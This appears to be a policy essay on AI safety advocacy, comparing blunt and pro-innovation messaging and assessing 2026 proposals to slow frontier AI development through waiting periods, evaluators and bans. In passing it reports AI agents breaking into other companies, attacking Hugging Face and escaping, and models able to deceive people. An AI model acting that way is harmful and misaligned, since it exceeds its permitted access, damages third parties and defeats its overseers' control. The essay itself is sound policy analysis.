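Time seems short. Leicht expects the next Congress to fight over a large AI bill in 2027, before the presidential primaries make compromise harder, and developers themselves now say frontier work is moving too fast. This favours a law that can pass soon, as long as it does something about the danger soon.

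Advocates have many more allies than in 2023. Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do more harm than good, and Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, according to NDTV Profit. Many of these allies care more about jobs or data centres than about losing control of AI, but an advocate no longer has to accept whatever a few sympathetic officials offer.

Both parties have receptive officials, but they want to hear different things. Obernolte and Cruz are working on AI bills and talk about American leadership, while Trump, whose signature a bill would need unless Congress had the votes to override him, has preferred voluntary pledges. The language of innovation is still useful with them. Democrats won control of the House, and Greg Casar, who chairs its progressive caucus, wants the new majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", as Miller, Dahlkamp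 and Wendler (2026) reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*. An advocate would probably do better with him by opening with the danger than with growth.

Whether the last condition is met depends on the bill. Illinois can amend its audit law, and other states can pass stricter ones. The FRONTIER Act as introduced fails the condition because of its preemption clause. Advocates could reasonably accept a weak federal law that left states free to go further. If they accepted one that overrode the states, they would give up their best route to a stronger law just as public support for it was growing.

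## Do blunt or accommodating messages persuade better?

In a 2025 essay on courage for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares urged people to say what they believe about the dangers of AI "loudly and often", perhaps especially if they work in policy. Advocates who lead with growth and American leadership usually assume that talk of extinction would put officials off, but Soares thinks the opposite is true.

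Soares uses "courage" to refer to the content of a message, not its tone, and he accepts that arrogance can cause a backlash. He expects candour to work partly because listeners pick up social cues, so an advocate who seems ashamed of her fears encourages other people to treat them as shameful. He also thinks a mild proposal makes a grave warning look insincere. He wrote that if people really expected AI to kill everyone, asking for annual reports would "practically be fishy".

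At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that self-improving AI could lead to a superintelligence that wiped out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had softened their message for someone already more worried than they sounded. But Soares doesn't name the official, so readers can't check whether the worry ever affected a vote.

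Soares also counted the responses when he and Eliezer Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This is a good result for a book with that title, but the sample is tiny. Even if the seven had been chosen at random, the true share of such professionals who would praise the book could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%, and they weren't chosen at random, because Soares and Yudkowsky picked whom to ask.

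Most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none were willing to do so publicly when Soares wrote his essay. An advocate who needs votes should give more weight to their silence than to the praise from retired generals and authors, who don't have to face voters or donors.

### Two readings of one veto

Friends of Soares helped draft SB 1047, the California bill on safety plans, audits and shutdown controls that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and the need for regulation strong enough to prevent it. After the veto, one of them told him that his advice had been dead wrong. The friend thought the bill was slightly too controversial and that a weaker one might have become law.

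Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought politicians had mistaken a bill about extinction for an attempt by big companies to capture the regulation of a normal young industry. He cited Cruz's warnings about China and Vance's remark that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents".

The veto couldn't settle the argument because both theories predicted it. If an observer thought the two theories equally likely, and each implied a 60% chance that Newsom would veto the bill, she should still think them equally likely after the veto. To tell them apart, she would need to see what happened to a milder bill and to a blunter one.

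California tried a milder bill a year later, and Newsom signed it. That supports the friend's view of how to get a bill passed. Soares could reply that a law without audits or shutdown controls was not what he wanted, and that nobody has tested the blunt version.

However, his own evidence about SB 1047 is weak. Neither Cruz nor Vance had a vote on a California bill, and Cruz was already warning about China in July 2023, months before Wiener introduced it, so the bill's cautious wording can't have caused Cruz's opinion. It is also hard to see why a stronger bill would have led Google, Meta and OpenAI to drop their opposition.

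The friend later admitted that the book's endorsements were "slightly breaking" their picture of the Overton window, but pointed out that courage working in 2025 doesn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

### Is tactical silence a kind of lying?

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour made a moral case for candour in a 2023 forum post. They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought work on human-level AI should stop, but considered this infeasible and publicly supported something milder. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, a term they used to include "hiding your beliefs, in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things".

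Leahy and Alfour's main example was the enthusiasm for responsible scaling policies, the voluntary frameworks that Anthropic and others were adopting. They said they had often heard that most people in AI safety disagreed with an immediate halt. If many of those people privately wanted one, their silence was making honest advocates look like a fringe.

One reader replied that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing. She deceives nobody unless she hides her preference for $20. By this standard, Holden Karnofsky was honest when he wrote the same year that he would pause AI immediately if he could, and then explained why he favoured lesser measures. Another reader suspected that many of the accused didn't want a halt, in which case Leahy and Alfour were mistaking disagreement for deceit.

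Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023 is a harder case. Senator Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then asked about jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry testifying beside him, told the senators that jobs were not Altman's worst fear. When they asked Altman again, he said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". A reader of Leahy and Alfour's post called this a lie of omission. Altman's answers were true, but a senator who heard only those answers would not have learned that he had once written about human extinction.

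An advocate who talks about innovation can avoid this problem. She may choose which of her reasons to give first, but if a senator asks whether testing would be enough, she should tell him that she wants a pause. She should also correct him unprompted if he has plainly misunderstood her. Leahy and Alfour demand more, saying that people should be honest even if honesty increases the risk of doom. Whether blunt messages persuade anyone matters to their further claim that hiding one's beliefs is "a terrible strategy", but not to that moral claim.

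### What do experiments on the public show?

Some critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings will distract people from the harms AI is causing now. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). Participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with the control group.

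| What participants rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, from 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they happen, from 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, from 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

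An asterisk marks an effect that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The only result that suggests distraction, the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, narrowly missed significance after that correction and did not recur in Study 3. In Study 1, the extinction headlines made people slightly more worried about immediate harms.

The headlines changed people's beliefs about extinction only slightly. The rise of 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range. Participants answered in the same session, so the effect may have faded within days. They still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

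These results are evidence against the idea that individual readers have a fixed amount of worry to divide among AI's dangers. Governments and funders might still neglect present harms, because their budgets are fixed. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people describe AI, draws the same distinction and treats the effect on institutions as an open question.

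Existential risk came last when researchers asked people which warnings would move them to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages on six themes. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

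Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations:

- People avoid reminders of their own death.
- They underestimate exponential growth, so rapid AI progress seems unrealistic to them.
- They engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives.

These explanations are plausible, but the survey measured which messages people preferred, not whether any message changed anyone's mind or led them to write to Congress. Some message also had to rank last, even if all 18 work. The survey took place before OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less abstract.

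The most popular message may also win support for the wrong policy, as Leicht warns about broad coalitions. To use invented figures, suppose a message about jobs moves 30 out of 100 people to contact their representative, and three of them ask for limits on frontier AI. If a message about extinction moves only ten people but six ask for those limits, it produces twice as many requests for them. A real comparison would have to count what people asked for as well as how many acted.

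Trippenbach and colleagues' survey didn't include innovation among its six themes, so it doesn't show whether advocates should talk about innovation instead of danger. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides more relevant evidence from an experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between sets of AI rules with different features. Respondents in every country preferred rules that put safety ahead of innovation, and on average they preferred government authority to private authority. Advocates who talk about innovation are therefore accommodating politicians and companies more than the public.

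However, people can sincerely agree in a survey that a danger matters and still never vote on it. Nobody in the experiment had to give up income or a useful product to get safer AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a July 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters in which 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But when Trippenbach's organisation, the Seismic Foundation, surveyed about 10,000 people in America and Europe two years later, they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

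### ControlAI's briefings to British lawmakers

Evidence about politicians is much scarcer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study of what American policymakers thought about AI, a survey of 690 local officials about adopting technologies such as self-driving cars. Advocates also can't tell from officials' views alone which arguments would change their minds.

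The best record of blunt lobbying comes from ControlAI, the group whose campaign Alfour designed. In late 2024 it began asking British lawmakers to sign a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Staffers and MPs who saw the wording warned that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". By May 2025, one in three lawmakers the group had met had signed, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* by García Martínez, who gave most of the briefings.

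The warnings about the word "extinction" were clearly wrong. By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not yet signed when they met the group later did so. These figures come from a forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author, who belong to a community that works with ControlAI and disclosed the conflict of interest.

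But the campaign was also partly accommodating. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, gives the full statement, which also says that specialised AI systems "boost growth, innovation, and public services". Its only request is for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, which the government had already promised. Politicians were therefore willing to sign a grave warning alongside a pro-innovation sentence and a fairly moderate request, which counts against Soares's claim that mild proposals make grave warnings look insincere.

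ControlAI also relied on other people's authority. García Martínez advised against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because lawmakers would then expect the advocate to prove it. She showed them the 2023 statement on extinction risk and let them read the names of the scientists and chief executives who had signed it, which may have persuaded them more than ControlAI's candour did.

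The first signatures were the hardest to get, but after 40 or 50, supporters began introducing ControlAI to their colleagues. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may owe more to these introductions than to a better message. García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but signatures rose only from just over 100 in February to 125 in May. Fortune (2026) still reported more than 125 at the end of July.

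lgonza and their co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest. It gained about eight lawmakers a month, compared with fewer than four for Zero Hour, a climate campaign. The comparison is less flattering if we count only members of the House of Commons. ControlAI had about 46 of them after 16 months, or roughly three a month. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in a year. It had far more public support and better political contacts when it began, so ControlAI still did well for a group with about three people lobbying Parliament.

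A better test would randomly assign lawmakers to a briefing about extinction or one about innovation and national security, then ask both groups to support the same bill. This would take many meetings, because even with 70 lawmakers in each group and about half of all the lawmakers agreeing, chance alone would produce a gap of 17 percentage points or more about one time in twenty.

### From signatures to laws

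Some of ControlAI's signatories also took action in Parliament. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a debate on superintelligence in January 2026 and thanked the group for help with his speech (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

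Later in the year, Sobel went further and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development of superintelligence. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it. Their request is stronger evidence for candour than the original statement, because the country might have to give something up under a ban and the government had never promised one.

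The government said a ban was not the right approach. Sobel's proposal was a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law without the government's help, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The Commons scheduled the next debate for 13 November, but the bill was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

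Ministers were also hearing from the other side. lgonza and their co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry in little over a year, compared with about one with ControlAI. ControlAI had mostly persuaded backbenchers, who can sign a statement without having to carry it out.

In America, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI "superintelligence" in September 2026. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quoted Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity". The bill would pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place, and breaking the ban could lead to up to 20 years in prison. These demands are strong enough to make the sponsors' warning seem sincere. But Pinsent Masons thought the bill had little chance in a Republican Congress, and its sponsors will have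 to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027.

Accommodating advocates can point to laws in California, New York and Illinois, while blunt advocates so far have signatures, speeches and bills. But the blunt campaigns are newer and ask for much more, so their lack of laws doesn't prove that bluntness doesn't work.

### When do radicals help moderates?

Blunt advocates could be useful even if they never get a law passed, because they might make milder proposals look reasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested this radical flank effect in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). In two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, participants read about a moderate group and a second group in the same movement, either animal rights or climate action. When the second group was radical, participants supported the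 moderate group more, even though its description was the same. They also saw it as less radical and identified with it more.

The effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, not from radical aims. Sobel's bill and the Sanders ban are radical demands that politicians have made by conventional means, so the finding doesn't support the hope that they will make transparency rules look moderate. Legislators may react differently from survey participants, since they compare bills more often than they compare protest groups.

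In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines studied donations to the main American civil rights organisations between 1957 and 1970. He found that outside donors gave much more to moderate groups, such as the National Urban League, as radical groups became more prominent. Donors may also have been rewarding the moderates' own successes, so the radicals' prominence may not explain the whole increase.

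Radicals can also harm their own cause. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) found that non-violent protests in the 1960s increased support for civil rights, but violent ones pushed some white voters towards the Republicans. Violence against AI companies would probably be disastrous for safety advocates, including the many who had nothing to do with it.

Even if the public clearly distinguished AI safety's radicals from its moderates, as Leicht thinks it must, the moderates would need a bill ready when the radicals attracted attention. In 2026, the British Parliament's human rights committee wanted a general AI bill and the US Congress had the FRONTIER Act, both milder than a ban. If ministers or senators adopt one of these as the sensible alternative, that would be some evidence for the effect. Pause advocates might still be dissatisfied, since the effect would have helped pass a law they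 consider too weak.

### Messages that resonate and messages that challenge

The sociologist Myra Marx Ferree offers a reason to choose a message that is likely to lose at first. In *Resonance and Radicalism* (2003), she compared how American and German feminists argued for abortion rights. She calls a message resonant if it fits ideas that a country's courts, parties and newspapers already accept, and radical if it challenges them.

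An argument that resonates in one country can be radical in another. American courts already protected individuals from government interference, so feminists there did well by arguing that abortion was a private choice. In Germany, the constitutional court had ruled in 1975 that the state must protect fetal life, so arguments about protecting and helping pregnant women resonated, while it was radical to claim that a woman had the right to decide for herself.

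Messages that resonate with accepted ideas also push aside people whose demands don't fit those ideas. American feminists who argued for abortion rights on privacy grounds were asking the government to stay out, which gave them little basis for asking it to pay for poor women's abortions. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on most federal funding for abortion, reasoning that a right to choose did not include a right to public money.

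A pro-innovation message for AI safety resonates in Washington and may help to pass a testing law, but it gives an advocate little basis for asking for a pause. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied millions of news articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. They identified whether to slow AI down or speed it up as one of the main debates through which people make sense of the technology. In that debate, an advocate who praises innovation may sound as if she wants to speed AI up.

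A radical demand can still be made in familiar language. When Sobel introduced his ban, he praised AI's benefits for science, medicine and prosperity, then told MPs "we need to take back control". "Take back control" was the best-known slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union, and he used it to ask for something no British government has supported.

Advocates with a radical message hope to change what later politicians consider reasonable, so a single vote is a poor measure of their success. When ControlAI began its briefings, lgonza and their co-author could find only one sitting legislator in the world, Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. Less than two years later, more than 70 members of one parliament wanted to ban superintelligence. The escapes and break-ins by AI agents that summer surely explain part of the change, but someone first had to tell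 those MPs and peers what superintelligence was.

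## Does "pacing the frontier" answer the critics?

By 2026, some politicians wanted to ban superintelligence, and many of the people building AI had begun asking governments to slow them down. Critics of pro-innovation arguments say that someone who accepts the growth and race premises cannot easily ask for a slowdown. AI executives accept both premises more fully than most senators do, so their proposals are a good test of that criticism, provided the slowdown they want is large enough to matter.

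### The employees' letter

In July, AI employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of only a few sentences. The signatories began with the hope that AI could create "a dramatically better future", then warned that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked for the tools to slow down, but not yet for a slowdown, and justified this as a way "to realize AI's potential".

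Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, admired how the letter was drafted. People could sign without believing a slowdown was already necessary, and the word "pace" distinguished the request from older demands for a pause or a shutdown. The drafters also avoided spelling out the full danger. He would have gone further, but he thought a stronger letter would have lost signatories.

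Some very senior people signed the letter, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. But the signatories didn't agree on much beyond the text. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI and Danny Sawyer of Google signed without agreeing to slow anything down. Achiam wrote that he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Sawyer thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

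Despite the letter's careful wording, CNN's story *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) presented it as a call to slow down now. Mowshowitz complained that opponents ignored the difference between preparing the means to slow down and using them. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter.

### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

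He proposed three steps. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where existing law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

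Amodei had told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries. He now said he had opposed one because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or mount cyberattacks, so using them to study the control of dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thought that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, an argument that doesn't depend on valuing growth.

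He also reassured readers who did care about it. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and that in a coordinated slowdown developers could keep their commercial advantage and America its lead. But "pacing" could describe almost any speed. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives in a country or in the world, which would cover both a two-week wait and a ten-year stop.

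Amodei became more specific on 30 November. He proposed five principles for federal legislation, far stricter than Anthropic's draft bill of the month before:

- Developers would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they licensed, would examine frontier models. The government could block a model's release, and also its training or its use inside the company.
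- Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. An agency could make the wait substantially longer.
- Regulators could stop developers from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards had improved to match.

Anthropic took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable ones for the first 14 days after training. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security.

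But Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. The first reason is the race premise, and the second puts a high value on growth and cures for disease. Critics say these two premises will make a pause unsayable, and Amodei uses both to reject one.

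The other reasons depend on the third, however. If nobody can build the technology safely, its benefits will never arrive and a country gains nothing by building it first. Amodei accepts this, since he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible. He therefore disagrees with pause advocates mainly about whether safe development is possible on anything like the present schedule, and he could lose that argument without giving up either premise.

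### How much time would each step buy?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated what the proposals would achieve. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) used the group's model of how AI could speed up its own development. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) applied the same model to superintelligence.

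| Waiting period before a new model may help build others | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's researchers kept working during those weeks, so they could still improve the methods they would use in January.

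A waiting period buys less time per model than its length suggests, because, as Gould and Bostock point out, researchers carry on with the best model they may already use. Suppose the old model makes research go twice as fast as people could manage alone, and the new one makes it go three times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of human research instead of 180. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 60 in 20 days, so the wait has cost it 20 days. In general,

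*delay = waiting period × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)*

and the total grows as one generation of models follows another.

These figures are very uncertain. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. He calls these assumptions generous. Congress is very unlikely to act by then, and Amodei's wait would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could make many modest upgrades without triggering it. The two sets of results agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from one model. If AI speeds up research less than that model implies, the waits would gain even less time, but the world would need it less urgently.

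Amodei's own standard was an extra year or two, and on these estimates his proposed 60-day wait would add about a third of a year. If longer waits added time at the same rate, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The rate seems to fall as the wait lengthens, from 2.6 days of delay per day of waiting at 14 days to 2.1 at 60, so the wait would have to be even longer. Amodei's framework would let an agency extend the wait, but if the agency started with 60 days, a developer with a finished model would have strong reason to object to an extension.

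The mathematician Olle Häggström made a rougher calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Anthropic's models would bring AI that nobody could stop. Six 14-day waits would then add up to a delay of 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each one. He compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. After the September essay he thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50 km/h, but after the second essay he revised this to 85.

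These calculations measure only how long dangerous AI is delayed, but Amodei said Anthropic needed the six weeks to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve the model's alignment. Better security would be worth having even if the six weeks didn't delay dangerous AI at all. Lifland also sees some value in practising a waiting period before a longer one becomes necessary.

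According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), published by the partisan site Freedom Bunker, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could lose a good deal of business in six weeks and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a business risk, and that the company's shares rose about 7% on the morning the essay came out. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise can't entirely reflect investors' opinion of the delay.

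### Is a slowdown without China long enough?

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time safety needs. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and therefore requires an international agreement. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he admits Amodei never says so.

He thinks America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. His group has proposed an international slowdown, called Plan A, but he would also accept Plan S, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposal to ban dangerous AI until people know how to build it safely. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would turn to what he calls Plan B, in which America resumes development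 as slowly as it can without losing and takes steps to slow China down.

Under Plan B, America accepts the race premise only after testing it. In the earlier payoff tables, America's best choice could depend on how likely China was to slow down too. Lifland wants to find out how likely that is by having America make an offer that requires a sacrifice. Amodei also wants talks with China, but he has ruled out the pause that would be the sacrifice.

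Amodei's more modest slowdown does have the advantage that America could probably carry it out alone without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if it could not copy American work. Limits on American developers would leave Chinese developers less to copy, so they would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. A four-month delay is shorter than even the smaller estimate. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei makes a similar argument, adds that America can hold China back in other ways, and supports three bills to do so.

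This helps to explain the odd length of the proposed delays, sixty to ninety days. A country can delay for roughly that long without losing its lead or relying on its rival. That limit is sensible for someone who accepts the race, but the length of a country's lead doesn't show how long alignment research will take.

### Could a safety case become a stamp of approval?

Amodei's fifth principle ties the speed of development to the quality of a developer's safeguards. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) criticises a popular way of doing this, in which a company must make a convincing argument, called a safety case, that its model won't cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors reject the safety case, the company must stop until it has addressed their concerns.

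Westover doubts that anyone can yet write a good safety case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements about complicated documents, and they would be under great pressure to let development continue. He expects dangerous models to pass and companies to carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval", which he describes as a sort of safetywashing or regulatory capture.

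Even good auditors would struggle with repeated decisions. If they caught 90% of dangerous models, they would have only a 53% chance of catching six in a row.

Westover goes on to imagine a magic box that could always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. He would still object to relying on it, for several reasons:

- Thieves could steal a developer's methods and build a dangerous model themselves, even if the developer never deployed one.
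- A plan to stop at the edge of a cliff is risky when the brakes may work more slowly than the driver expects.
- Other countries will find it hard to believe a promise to stop later, whereas slowing down now proves that a company or country means it.
- Developers would have a reason to avoid testing or releasing models in ways that might reveal bad behaviour, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

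Westover prefers cruder limits that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a particular model. A government could bar developers from using any model less than six months old for AI research, or cap the computing power they use for that research at 10% of its level at the end of 2026. Inspectors could check compliance with these rules more easily than they could check a safety argument. But the rules would block harmless work along with dangerous work, and Westover admits that slowing down too much has downsides.

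Lifland shares his colleague's preference for caps on computing power but still wants the government to be able to block models. He expects the government's decisions to be contested and often poor, but thinks this is better than letting companies with a stake in the outcome decide. The blocking power Amodei proposes could therefore be worth having alongside a fixed limit on speed. It is most dangerous if it replaces that limit, because a model that has passed an audit is harder to stop than one nobody has examined.

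### Can evaluators inside a company be independent?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf objects that Amodei trusts AI companies to regulate themselves and asks only for rules that would help Anthropic against its rivals. Karpf wrote that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public."

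Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He thought evaluators without that backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

Karpf's most practical point is about evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic's success. If they earn a fifth of that for similar work alongside Anthropic's staff, they will eventually apply to join the company, and may be reluctant to annoy it in the meantime. Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the research organisation Amodei named as a possible evaluator, is too small and too close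 to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time.

Amodei partly answered this. In September he had asked governments to make other developers accept evaluators, and by November he wanted the law to require evaluators at every developer, including Anthropic. That would stop a company from dismissing evaluators it disliked, but it would not settle who pays them or where they work next. A law could also charge developers a fee, have the government use it to pay the evaluators, and bar evaluators from jobs at those companies for several years.

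Evaluators who are not fully independent of a developer can still produce findings that help its critics. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI had sped up research inside Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, took it as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. He concluded that many of the paths to avoiding catastrophe required a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. Few critics outside the company could have made that case so precisely without METR's report.

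### Slowing down or never building it

On the night Amodei published his second essay, Representative Greg Casar wrote, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quoted him promoting the bill he had introduced with Senator Sanders to ban superintelligence: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

A better waiting period would not satisfy Casar, because he and Amodei have different goals. Amodei wants very powerful AI to arrive once developers have made it safe, so he values extra time if researchers use it well. Someone who wants a permanent ban objects to building it at any speed. Lifland takes a position between the two: he would prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and then allow it.

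Amodei makes the same two objections to a ban as to a pause. An American law would not bind China, and it would forgo the benefits of a technology that he thinks can be safe. The first objection is a reason to seek a treaty as well as a law. The second is stronger against a permanent ban than a conditional one, because a permanent ban would remain even if researchers learned how to make the technology safe.

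The two sides could still support many of the same measures. A government trying to enforce a ban would need to know which models companies were training, what those models could do, and whether developers were hiding anything. Risk assessments, government testing, embedded evaluators and a power to stop training inside a company would all help with enforcement. Passing Amodei's first three principles into law would therefore make the Sanders and Casar bill easier to enforce later.

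### "Go ahead": the administration's reply

Within two days of the September essay, President Trump had rejected the idea of slowing down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He soon wrote of "a sick conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centres" that pleased only China, and warned "Treasonists" and "Traitors". Amodei had promised to protect America's lead and insisted on keeping chips from China, but this made no visible difference.

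David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave a cleverer answer. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. He argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. If they demanded regulation first, he said, he would know they really wanted regulatory capture or an advantage in the midterm elections.

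Häggström, who expects Anthropic's plans to end in human extinction, also thinks the company should act alone. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), a position safety advocates were debating that autumn. Although Häggström wants to stop superintelligence and Sacks wants to stop a law, both reject Amodei's claim that he needs his rivals' agreement.

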